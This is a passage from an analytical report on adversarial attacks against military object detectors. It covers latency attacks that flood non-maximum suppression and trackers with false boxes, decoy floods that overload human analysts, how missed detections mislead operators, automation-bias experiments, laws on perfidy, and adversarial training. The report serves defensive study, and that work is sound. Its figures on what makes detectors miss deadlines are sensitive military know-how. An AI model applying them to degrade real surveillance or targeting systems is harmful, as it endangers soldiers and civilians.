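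If few boxes overlap, non-maximum suppression (NMS) discards almost none of them and has to compare nearly every pair, which is close to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes.

| Candidate boxes | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | about 50 million |
| 25,000 | about 312 million |

The worst case grows quadratically, not factorially as Shapira and colleagues describe it. A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, and the network uses part of that time.

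A graphics processor does many of the fifty million comparisons at once, so it may be able to finish them within 33 ms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, found that NMS time stays almost constant until the number of boxes reaches a threshold that depends on the processor, then grows with the square of the number of boxes. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) uses the same rule and notes that the work alternates between the graphics processor, which calculates the overlaps, and the main processor, which discards the boxes. Chen's team timed the smallest YOLOv5 model on Nvidia's Jetson NX, a compact computer for devices such as robots. One attacked picture with 11,925 candidates took 22.6 ms in total, within the 33 ms limit, while another with 22,363 took 128.9 ms. An attacker therefore has to push the detector close to its maximum number of boxes.

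### Three attacks on NMS

Daedalus, the earliest of these attacks, shrinks the detector's boxes so that they no longer overlap and NMS cannot remove them. It was meant to ruin the detector's output, and it cut mAP to almost zero with about 1,500 boxes.

Phantom Sponges is designed to slow an object detector. Like TNO's attack on military video, it applies the same perturbation to every frame. Shapira and colleagues computed the perturbation to lift as many candidates as possible over the confidence threshold, shrink their boxes, and leave the original detections intact. Random noise of the same size did not slow non-maximum suppression.

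Chen's team, which developed the Overload attack, showed that shrinking the boxes adds relatively little delay. They varied how readily NMS discarded boxes on attacked pictures. In a typical case, the total time was 200 ms when 550 boxes survived and 245 ms when all 24,381 did. The time depends mainly on how many boxes enter NMS, so Overload raises the boxes' scores so that more of them enter, concentrating on parts of the picture that do not yet contain many boxes.

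The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a later attack, Groundswell, that also steers the false boxes towards areas where they interfere least with real objects. All the figures in the table come from altered image files and a known YOLOv5s model.

| Attack | Processor | Normal time per frame | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges, strongest setting | Quadro T1000 | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms |
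| Overload | Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| Overload | 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| Overload | A100, a data-centre processor | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| Groundswell, strongest setting | desktop processor | 15.2 ms | 41.4 ms |
| Groundswell, stealthier setting | RTX 3090 | 15.2 ms | 24.0 ms |

Phantom Sponges cut the frame rate from about 40 per second to 16. The paper reports this as a 251% increase in time, but the same video took 31 seconds instead of 12.3, an increase of about 150%. Overload cut the rate on the Jetson from 43.5 frames per second to 4.3. Altering a quarter of the frames was enough to raise the average time per frame to 81 ms.

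An attack that slows a detector a lot usually also makes its output look abnormal. In a test on driving pictures, the strongest settings of Phantom Sponges and Groundswell each preserved only 18% of the original detections. A gentler version of Phantom Sponges preserved 77%, but it still raised NMS time from 2.2 ms to 13 ms and made the whole process take 45% longer. The same increase on the 24.7 ms in the table would give about 36 ms, just over the budget. Groundswell's stealthier setting preserved 64% and stayed under the budget.

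Shapira and colleagues hoped that preserving the real detections would let the attack go unnoticed for longer. This may work against an automatic check on recall, but a person looking at the screen would also see the false boxes. The team lists removing those boxes from the final output as future work.

### What a late answer costs

The effect of a slower detector depends on what the rest of the system does with frames the detector cannot process in time. Suppose frames arrive 30 times a second and each takes 230 ms to process, as on the Jetson under attack. Software that always skips to the newest frame will still give about four results a second, each roughly a quarter of a second old. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 2.3 metres between results, which a tracker watching a road could probably handle.

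Software that queues frames does much worse. After ten seconds of attack, the computer has processed only 43 of the 300 frames that have arrived. Its newest result shows the scene as it was 8.6 seconds earlier, so the vehicle is 86 metres from its symbol on the map, and the gap keeps growing. The same slowdown can therefore be anything from a nuisance to fatal, depending on the software's design. It would also matter far more to a drone closing on a target than to a camera on a mast.

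The survey similarly notes that most researchers measure how much longer a single component takes in the laboratory, but readers can learn little from this unless they also know how much spare time the system has and what it does when an answer is late.

### Results that depend on the exact model

A Phantom Sponges perturbation computed only on YOLOv5s failed against YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. It left only 5 to 10 candidates, and NMS took no longer than usual. When Shapira and colleagues computed one perturbation on all three versions together, it produced between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates on each. They concluded that an attacker does not need to know which version is in use, but this holds only if that version is among those used to compute the perturbation.

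Monteuuis and colleagues independently re-tested Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and a successor to Phantom Sponges on 15 YOLO models, with mostly negative results for the attacks. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports the re-test in detail. None of the attacks transferred between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version. The two attacks that use one perturbation for all images failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving.

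Monteuuis's team also concluded that no attack could push a detector past a time budget of 100 to 500 ms if NMS ran on a graphics processor. They measured NMS on artificial boxes and calculated how many an attacker would need, rather than timing each attack on each machine. Most of Overload's results are compatible with this conclusion, since 54 ms on an A100 exceeds a budget of 33 ms but not one of 100 ms. The 230 ms on the Jetson NX is not. The disagreement matters because a drone would run its detector on a small onboard computer like the Jetson. Timing the attack on the actual device would settle it.

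### Caps on boxes

The simplest way to limit the attack is to cap the number of boxes passed to NMS. YOLOv5 allows up to 25,000 and YOLOv8 only 8,000, which reduces the worst case from about 312 million comparisons to 32 million. When NMS ran on an ordinary processor in the re-test, attacks could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second. A cap of 1,000 would leave at most half a million comparisons, which would take almost no time.

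Widely used YOLO software also caps the number of boxes that leave NMS, at 300 by default. The cap doesn't speed up NMS, because it applies after the comparisons, but it limits how many boxes later stages must process. When Monteuuis's team lowered it to 10, the four attacks left 6 to 8 boxes per picture instead of 152 to 300. However, a cap of 10 would also drop twenty vehicles from a scene with thirty, even without an attack.

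A cap on the boxes entering NMS has a similar drawback. The software keeps the candidates with the highest scores, so if a thousand false boxes outscore a half-hidden carrier, the cap removes the carrier, and the attacker has hidden a vehicle without slowing the system. Shapira and colleagues note that a time limit harms availability, as the attacker intended, because it interrupts the detector whenever it runs late. Chen and colleagues add that some software processes pictures in groups and skips the rest of a group when time runs out on one picture.

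### Detectors without NMS

Some detectors have no separate step for removing duplicate boxes. Chen's team says that Overload cannot be applied directly to two of these, DETR and CenterNet. Newer examples are YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, which was one of the stronger detectors in the test on military scenes from France and Norway. These three are trained to give one box per object. They evaluate a fixed number of possible boxes in every frame, 8,400 in the two YOLO models and 300 in RT-DETR, so a false box changes what they report but not how long they take.

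Other ways of saving time can bring the problem back. Some vision transformers speed up by discarding image regions that look unimportant. According to the survey, one attack forced such models to keep every region, which raised the number of operations by 44% to 100% without changing the answer. Another did so with a patch covering as little as 2% of the image. Some networks stop early on easy images, so a designer can have a small device process those and send the hard ones to a remote server. An attack called DeepSloth forced 96% of inputs in one such system to the server. In one test on small images, the average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 ms, which is harmless over a fast connection. The effect would be worse for a drone that had to send nearly every frame over a weak or jammed radio link.

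### Flooding the tracker

Detectors without NMS still usually feed a tracker, which false boxes can slow. For each frame, a typical tracker predicts where every known object should now be and compares these predictions with the new boxes to decide which box belongs to which object. With 20 tracks and 20 boxes, it has 400 pairs to consider. Unmatched boxes start new tracks, and the tracker keeps a track for a while after its object disappears, often for 30 frames, so false boxes that appear in new places each time add tracks faster than the tracker drops them until the first ones expire. If 300 of them arrived in every frame, the tracker could end up with 9,000 tracks and 2.7 million pairs per frame. A cap on the boxes leaving NMS limits the number of boxes per frame but doesn't directly limit the number of tracks.

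SlowTrack exploits this in altered video. The original paper reports that tracking took 454 times as long on average, and the whole camera system 28 times as long. A later test on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful member of the same family as the NX, found a smaller but still severe slowdown. Tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 ms as the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,678. The standard tracking accuracy score also fell from 57 to 1, so the failure would be obvious.

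Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested whether detectors without NMS avoid the problem. They computed one perturbation for each of three detectors, with full knowledge of the model, and added it to driving videos they had not used to compute it. Detection time changed by no more than 1%. The table shows how much longer detection and tracking together took on the Jetson AGX Orin.

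| Detector and tracker | Budget | Time compared with normal | Frames later than 33 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR with ByteTrack | 8/255 | 1.09 times | none |
| YOLO26 with ByteTrack | 8/255 | 1.18 times | none |
| YOLOv10 with ByteTrack | 8/255 | 1.47 times | none |
| YOLOv10 with ByteTrack | 32/255 | 6.9 times | 62% |
| Worst case, with the OC-SORT tracker | 32/255 | 13.5 times | all |

At 8/255, the budget in most research on faint perturbations, the attack had only a minor effect, raising the average number of boxes on six sample frames from 7.5 to 10.5. The severe delays came at 32/255, which changes each value by up to an eighth of the full range and would often be visible. RT-DETR resisted the attack on nearly empty roads, but in crowded scenes it overloaded the tracker more than the other detectors did. A tracker that also corrects for camera motion missed deadlines even at the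 smallest budgets.

### Which attacks worked outside a file

Researchers obtained most of these results by altering images after the camera had recorded them. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists a few exceptions, all from self-driving car research except Daedalus.

| Attack | How it reached the system | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Daedalus | Printed posters | False boxes that NMS could not remove; designed to mislead, not to delay |
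| DetStorm | Projector | About six times as many detected objects; delays of up to 8.1 seconds |
| SlowPerception | Projector | Average delay of 2.5 seconds; collisions in 97% of simulated drives |
| CP-FREEZER | Radio messages between cars that share sensor data | More than 90 times the normal delay, over 3 seconds per frame, on real vehicles |

The physical delays are much longer than the digital ones, although printed patterns generally work worse than altered files. The most likely explanation is that the systems differed. A tracker that keeps false objects, or NMS on a slow processor without a tight cap, could cause delays of seconds where a fast graphics processor loses milliseconds. Monteuuis's team could not check DetStorm because its code was not public. The collisions took place in a simulator, and according to the survey, none of the experiments was a full road test.

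A projector is also poorly suited to attacking a surveillance drone, because it works at short range on a surface that is not too bright, and a drone looks down at sunlit ground from a hundred metres or more. CP-FREEZER may be closer to military practice, since vehicles and drones increasingly share sensor data. But the attacker has to send a message that the other vehicles accept as genuine, which good authentication should make difficult. The survey mentions no latency attack on aerial or military video.

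### One analyst and eighty alerts

It takes thousands of false boxes per frame to overload a processor, but one a minute may be enough to overload a person.

Suppose a detector sends an analyst 20 real alerts an hour and each takes 2 minutes to check, which fills 40 minutes of every hour. If an opponent adds 60 false alerts an hour, the analyst gets 160 minutes of work every hour and the backlog grows by 100 minutes. After three hours, a new alert joins a 300-minute queue and waits five hours. If the attack stops after one hour, the analyst has 20 spare minutes an hour and needs five hours to clear the backlog.

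The delay begins well before the analyst's hour is full. If alerts arrive at random moments, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait:

| False alerts per hour | Work per hour | Average wait before a check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 56 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 60 minutes | grows without limit |
| 60 | 160 minutes | grows by 100 minutes every hour |

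Eight false alerts an hour increase the wait sevenfold, to 14 minutes, even though the analyst can still check every alert. That would be enough for an opponent who wanted a convoy to pass during the wait.

Checking all 80 alerts an hour at 2 minutes each would take three analysts. One analyst could check them all by spending 45 seconds on each, but would presumably make more mistakes. If the analyst instead checked 30 alerts at random, only 7 or 8 of the 20 real ones would be checked, and flooding would hide real vehicles as effectively as a pattern that defeats the detector. Checking the most confident alerts first would help if false alerts scored lower, but an attacker who computes the input that triggers them can raise their scores.

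At 30 frames per second, 60 false alerts an hour is one every 1,800 frames, so a cap of 300 boxes per frame would not prevent them. Most trackers would filter out single boxes, so each false object has to last long enough to form a track. A perturbation that produced the same false objects in the same places would create alerts only once. Dummies would also create alerts only once if the software remembers which sites an analyst has dismissed, and the opponent would then have to move them. Separate images have no tracker to filter out false objects. Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University tested altered radar images of ships that contained about one false ship each, so an analyst who received one image a minute would have some 60 false ships an hour.

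None of the studies of computed attacks above ran this experiment on analysts. Zhang and colleagues at RAND describe the tactic in their 2022 scenario, in which people confirm every detection of a valuable target and the opponent uses decoys to waste their time. The team studied only how an opponent hides and left decoys for future work. The arithmetic is simple, but it assumes that analysts spend 2 minutes on each alert. They may dismiss an obvious decoy in seconds, and the opponent would then need many more decoys.

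### Switching the system off

In RAND's scenario, the false alarms waste staff time "at least until Blue [the American side] is forced to ignore the AI system". Ignoring it would stop the false alarms from taking up staff time, but staff would also miss the real alerts.

In the example, ignoring the system can be sensible. Only a quarter of the alerts are real, so an analyst who checks 30 an hour at random finds 7 or 8 real ones. If the same analyst could find ten vehicles an hour by watching the video directly, they would do better without the detector. Raising the confidence threshold is a milder version of the same decision, since it ignores only the less confident alerts. Operators may stop trusting the system after far fewer or far more errors than this arithmetic suggests.

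Safeguards against slow inputs can also stop a system. Shumailov and colleagues recommend a cut-off, which stops any input that takes much longer than normal and returns an error. They consider this sufficient when the danger is a drained battery. For a vehicle that has to react in real time, they say designers must plan for the slowest case and provide a fallback, and they cite draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane. This is prudent on a civilian road, but if an uncrewed supply truck stops whenever its camera overloads, an opponent can halt it where they choose.

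This kind of denial can also outlast the attack that caused it. Zhang and colleagues point out that once defenders detect an adversarial input, they can often update the model against it trivially, but distrust may require changes in tactics and procedures. They estimate that training people takes weeks, so a detector could stay switched off long after its developers had repaired it.

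## What do false or missing outputs do to decisions?

A detector helps an operator by changing their estimate of how likely a vehicle is to be hostile. When an attack makes the detector's outputs wrong, the operator's estimate stays the same but the true probability changes, and the difference can be calculated.

### A thousand vehicles on one road

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 100 of them are hostile. The detector flags 90% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, giving 90 correct flags and 45 false ones. A flagged vehicle therefore has a 67% chance (90/135) of being hostile. Of the 865 unflagged vehicles, 10 (1.2%) are hostile. The operators know these figures from tests, so they stop the flagged vehicles and let the rest through.

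An opponent then finds a pattern that cuts detection of hostile vehicles from 90% to 10%.

| | Detector working | Attack unnoticed | Attack noticed, feed discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | no flags |
| Other vehicles flagged | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 | no flags |
| Chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile | 67% | 18% | no flags |
| Chance that an unflagged vehicle is hostile | 1.2% | 9.5% | 10% |
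| What the operator believes about an unflagged vehicle | 1.2% | 1.2% | 10% |

During the attack, an unflagged vehicle is almost as likely to be hostile as one picked at random, but the operator still thinks it is almost certainly safe. If a convoy meets ten unflagged vehicles, its commander will estimate an 11% chance that at least one is hostile, when the real chance is 63%. The error starts at perception, the lowest of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness.

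These rates are invented. A fall to 10% is plausible when the attacker knows the detector and can alter its image data, since TNO's strongest perturbation reduced recall to 4%. Printed patterns outdoors have usually had a smaller effect.

The operators might notice that the number of flags has dropped from 135 to 55 a day, but a drop would be harder to notice over a shorter period. If 20 vehicles pass in an hour, a working detector flags 2.7 of them on average and an attacked one flags 1.1, but even the working detector flags one or none in about 23% of such hours. Fewer flags could also mean that the opponent has left the area, as the operators hope.

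### From wrong to unusable

Once the operators discover the attack and discard the feed, each vehicle again has a 10% probability of being hostile. The integrity attack has then become an availability attack without further action by the opponent.

Discovering the attack only slightly increases the number of hostile vehicles caught. Suppose the soldiers at the checkpoint have time to stop 135 vehicles a day. With a working detector, they catch 90 hostile ones. During the unnoticed attack, they stop 55 vehicles and catch 10. Once they discover the attack and stop using the detector, they pick 135 at random and catch 13 or 14. The main gain is that the commander now has a correct estimate of the danger and can delay the convoy or send an escort.

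Suspecting an attack can do much of this damage even when there is none. If an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack is under way, the probability that an unflagged vehicle is hostile rises from 1.2% to about 3%, while the probability for a flagged vehicle falls only from 67% to 62%. Suspicion therefore reduces the value of a missing flag as evidence much more than that of a flag. An opponent may also benefit from a pattern that works on one road for one day if the other side responds by abandoning the detector on all roads.

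In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of the law on countermeasures against military AI, Kwik (2024) calls the crudest version of this tactic "random drop". The opponent tries to cause enough errors of any kind to make the owner withdraw the system. Kwik considers this easier than causing a specific error.

The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) describes a fictional case based on the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. Someone hands out turtle figurines at a market, and automatic sentry guns shoot the villagers who carry them home. Public outrage over this one kind of error forces the occupying army to retire all the guns.

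Losing a system does more harm to an armed force that has reorganised around it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that about twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System software to help find targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A unit that stopped trusting such software could not quickly bring back the staff that the software had replaced.

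### Do soldiers follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. It can lead a person to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The operators in the example show neither, since they use the published error rates correctly but don't know that the rates have changed. Automation bias would make their decisions worse, and some distrust of the machine might improve them.

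Kahn and her colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Each cadet classified ten pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, within 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. After seeing it, the cadet could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who did the same task in 2022 for a nine-country study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023).

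| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share of rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to let a wrong AI change their answer. They were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians, who were close to guessing. The cadets were still less likely to be swayed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. Trusting a tested adviser more is usually sensible, but it would not help against an adversarial example, because the detector in the example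 had also passed its tests.

The third row probably overstates algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the analysis counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the cadets received AI advice in about 44% of these. That comes to about 520 rounds in total, and the analysis includes 516. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those rounds. Many of the "rejections" therefore seem to be cadets who gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept it. The figures for wrong advice are sounder, because following it meant changing the answer.

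Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to detectors. The analysis covers only rounds in which participants could see every feature they needed, whereas an operator often cannot check the label of a vehicle that is a few pixels wide. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are the dangerous ones in the road example, because participants always received advice before they could act.

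### Labels on the screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), a study for the Australian Army by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two experiments from 2024, the first with 54 trainee officers and the second with 27. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away and watched twelve short clips in which a person approached. In one set of clips, the person took out either a rifle or a camera at the end. The trainee had to decide whether to shoot, and the video carried a correct mock AI label, an incorrect one or none. The first experiment showed no effect of the labels, so the team blurred and darkened the video for the second, expecting people to rely on labels more when they could see less.

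The table gives the estimated probability of a correct decision. Each row after the first changes one thing about the first row's scene.

| Scene | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Person in military clothing with a rifle, incorrect label | 94% | 87% |
| Correct label instead | 94% | 90% |
| No label | 95% | 70% |
| Camera instead of a rifle | 32% | 20% |

Only the change from rifle to camera had a statistically significant effect. The team concluded that vision AI neither helps nor harms when people trust their own eyes. That conclusion is reasonable for the clear video, but 27 people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect for the blurred one, where the estimate was 17 points lower with no label than with an incorrect one. The researchers had also briefed everyone on the limits of AI target recognition, which operators under fire may not have in mind.

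The camera result is more worrying than any of the label results. Even in clear video, the cadets would have shot a person with a camera about two times in three, an error the team attributes to the camera's unusual shape. Reviewers who ignore a wrong label can therefore still make their own mistakes.

### Distrust and its price

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment, run with two colleagues, on how people approve strikes. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians might die. They found no automation bias, and the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), apparently of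 the same study, explanations made people evaluate the algorithm's recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, but it is some evidence against the common assumption that people will approve whatever a machine proposes.

Aversion to automated outputs can also lead to deaths. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress. If an earlier attack had made the crew distrust the system, the same mistake would have been more likely.

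There is less evidence on how trust changes after errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An opponent who waits until operators rely on a good detector should therefore gain more from a first attack than one who causes small errors early and keeps operators alert. This inference rests mainly on civilian research. The West Point experiment did not measure trust before and after participants saw the AI fail, so it does not show how many errors it takes before soldiers switch a detector off.

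### Missed, mislabelled, late or too many

A missed vehicle mostly endangers the side that uses the detector. The harm can happen without anyone making a decision, and the operators may never learn that the vehicle was in the picture. Alhajjar's examples are an explosive device mistaken for a rock and an enemy fighter mistaken for a bird.

A wrong label can lead to an attack on civilians or on the user's own forces, which cannot be undone, so an opponent needs to cause very few. If an opponent makes the detector in the example flag ten more civilian vehicles a day, the chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile falls only from 67% to 62%. That change would be hard to notice, and a strike on one of those vehicles might be all the opponent wanted. An attack that raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% would produce 540 flags a day, four times the usual number, and would probably be noticed.

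Acting on false information has the same consequences whatever its source. In 2026, a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, according to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. People first suspected AI-assisted targeting, but later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence. Nothing suggests that an adversarial example was involved, but one that made software label a school as a barracks would give the same people the same false information.

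Delay does the most harm when the target can move. With the fourteen-minute queue calculated earlier, a missile launcher that stops for ten minutes will be gone before the analyst gets to it, while a bridge will still be there. An analyst overloaded by this backlog also misses vehicles or rushes approvals.

Faster targeting leaves less time to check each of the software's outputs. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that might identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year with a system that could generate fifty a day. CIGI reports some 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. If each target needed an hour of independent checking, 1,000 targets would take 125 people a full eight-hour shift. A force that cannot spare them has to accept some of the outputs unchecked.

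### Would a reviewer catch the attack?

Most adversarial examples do not fool people, so a person who looks at the turtle still sees a turtle. In a 2020 article in IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argued that such attacks therefore need not destabilise military systems if people stay "in (or on) the loop", meaning that they approve each action or can at least intervene. Alhajjar's NATO essay makes the same recommendation, but it draws on Danks's article and is not independent support. The Australian experiment provides some independent support, since incorrect labels did not mislead gunners who had a clear view.

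Human review of a detector's flags can catch false flags but not missed vehicles. In the road example, a careful reviewer who looks at all 55 flagged vehicles can reject the 45 harmless ones, but never sees the 90 hostile vehicles that the detector did not flag.

Danks acknowledges this limit and adds that some sensors process their own data and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it. Even if it does, there may be no time to look at it. Software that explains its outputs would help only with the outputs it produces, not with missing ones. Danks notes that requiring explanations may also rule out some of the most accurate models.

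War on the Rocks (2026) calls this failure the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the system's choice. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander sees only one "best" target. Training people to be sceptical should help against automation bias but much less against the triage trap, because the commander has nothing to compare the target with.

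Others doubt that reviewers stay alert even to what they do see. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that systems which reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over their judgement. The experiments above give this only limited support among soldiers, but they lasted minutes, and the participants knew someone was testing their judgement. The results may not apply to an analyst in the sixth hour of a shift, after weeks of correct labels.

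The objection about missing alerts is the stronger of the two because it follows from how the systems work and does not depend on human psychology. It also fits what an opponent would normally want, which is for a vehicle to go unnoticed.

### Is fooling a detector an "attack" in law?

The law of war treats an attack as an act of violence and imposes specific duties on whoever carries it out. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, explain the two main ones. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only against combatants, and proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. An attacker must also take precautions, such as checking the target. When one side's adversarial pattern makes the other side's weapon fire at the wrong people, it is unclear who owes these duties.

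Kwik writes that no hard law specifically addresses whether misdirecting a weapon with an adversarial example is itself an attack. Countermeasures are generally lawful ruses, like smokescreens and decoys, and the side that fires remains the attacker even if a countermeasure makes its bomb miss. But lawyers increasingly define an attack by its violent effects, partly because of cyber operations, and under that definition placing a printed sticker could be an attack. Kwik proposes to decide by what the side using the countermeasure intended or could foresee.

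| What the opponent wants the system to do | Is this an attack by the opponent, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes, with duties towards any civilians nearby |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its shots on anything else | Yes, if harm is foreseeable |
| Miss the opponent's own forces | Usually not, unless a serious loss of military capacity counts as violence |
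| Make errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

Experts disagree about the third row. Under the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of specialists, the interfering side is responsible if it chooses the targets or intends indiscriminate fire. If it only foresees that the weapon will fire indiscriminately, the attacker's duties appear to stay with the weapon's owner. William Boothby, a lawyer whose work Kwik discusses, calls it a "parry" when someone deflects violence without choosing where it lands, and would not treat this as an attack. Kwik gives the example of false reports that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. The British presumably wanted only to draw the bombs away from military targets.

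Kwik would go further than the manual, because even a reasonable owner often cannot detect an adversarial example before it takes effect. If only the owner had duties, nobody in a position to foresee the harm would have to prevent it. This is a good reason, especially for patterns near civilians. His test also exempts an opponent who tampers with training data months before anyone uses the system, since the harm is then too remote to foresee. Under either view, the owner must still monitor its systems and keep them reliable, though Kwik limits this duty to attacks the owner could foresee and identify. The legal position of the operators on the road would therefore change when they discovered the pattern.

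### Pretending to be protected

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading them to trust that the law protects someone and then betraying that trust. Feigning surrender is the classic example. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains that belligerents came to protect certain symbols because unlimited deception left everyone worse off in the long run. Camouflage that hides a soldier is lawful, so a pattern that only removes the detector's box should be lawful too. The law is less clear if the pattern makes the detector output "Red Cross".

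In 2024, Kwik preferred the view that the rule against perfidy protects only people from being deceived, because a machine executes its programming and cannot be "fooled". He thought perfidy would be easier to argue if a human operator called off a strike because of the false label. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which he co-wrote with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei, takes the opposite view. They imagine uncrewed vehicles that make an enemy's software classify them as a medical convoy, get close and release armed drones. They argue that if the software withholds fire because of the signal, it has relied on the signal in every way that matters to the law.

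Their strongest argument is what they call a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army programs its systems to spare ambulances, the easier those systems are to exploit. If that exploitation were legal, armies would have a reason to make their software ignore the red cross. This argument is more persuasive than the debate over whether a machine can believe something, because the rule exists to keep protective signals trustworthy.

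Intent would still be hard to prove. The 2026 article covers only deliberate simulation of protected status, followed by an attack that harms people. But an opponent without access to the detector may know that a pattern fools it without knowing which label the pattern produces, so soldiers could go into battle unaware that the enemy's screens label them "Red Cross".

A related trick would make the enemy's surveillance software report dozens of civilians on the roof of an arms depot, so that the enemy cancels a strike as disproportionate. Using real civilians this way is human shielding, which the law forbids. Kwik is initially inclined to think that using imaginary civilians is not human shielding, because it puts nobody in danger, but he accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

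## Which defences work, and how well?

An armed force can train its networks to resist attacks, screen their input, keep them secret, or compare their outputs with data from other sensors. Most published tests of these measures used civilian photographs, and many defences that looked strong failed once the attacker took them into account.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training uses attacked pictures as training data. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step version gave a false sense of security, but the version that Madry and colleagues built on PGD in 2017 has held up. It looks for the weights θ that achieve

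min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's task of finding the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the minimum outside it is the defender's task. For each batch of pictures, PGD searches for the worst change with the weights fixed, and the training software then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Because PGD only approximates the true maximum, the method does not guarantee that a better attack will fail.

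Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that generating adversarial examples with the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Their best CIFAR-10 model needed 300 million computer-generated images, while the original dataset has 60,000.

Defended classifiers are usually compared on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The table combines a copy of the ranking from late 2020 with the figures that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the ranking in July 2026, when the newest model listed dated from 2024.

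| CIFAR-10 classifier, budget 8/255 | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues' method, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Tasks with more classes are harder. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the most robust model is 44.8% accurate under attack. On ImageNet, the most robust model is 78.8% accurate on unaltered images and 62.1% accurate under attack, but with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-100.

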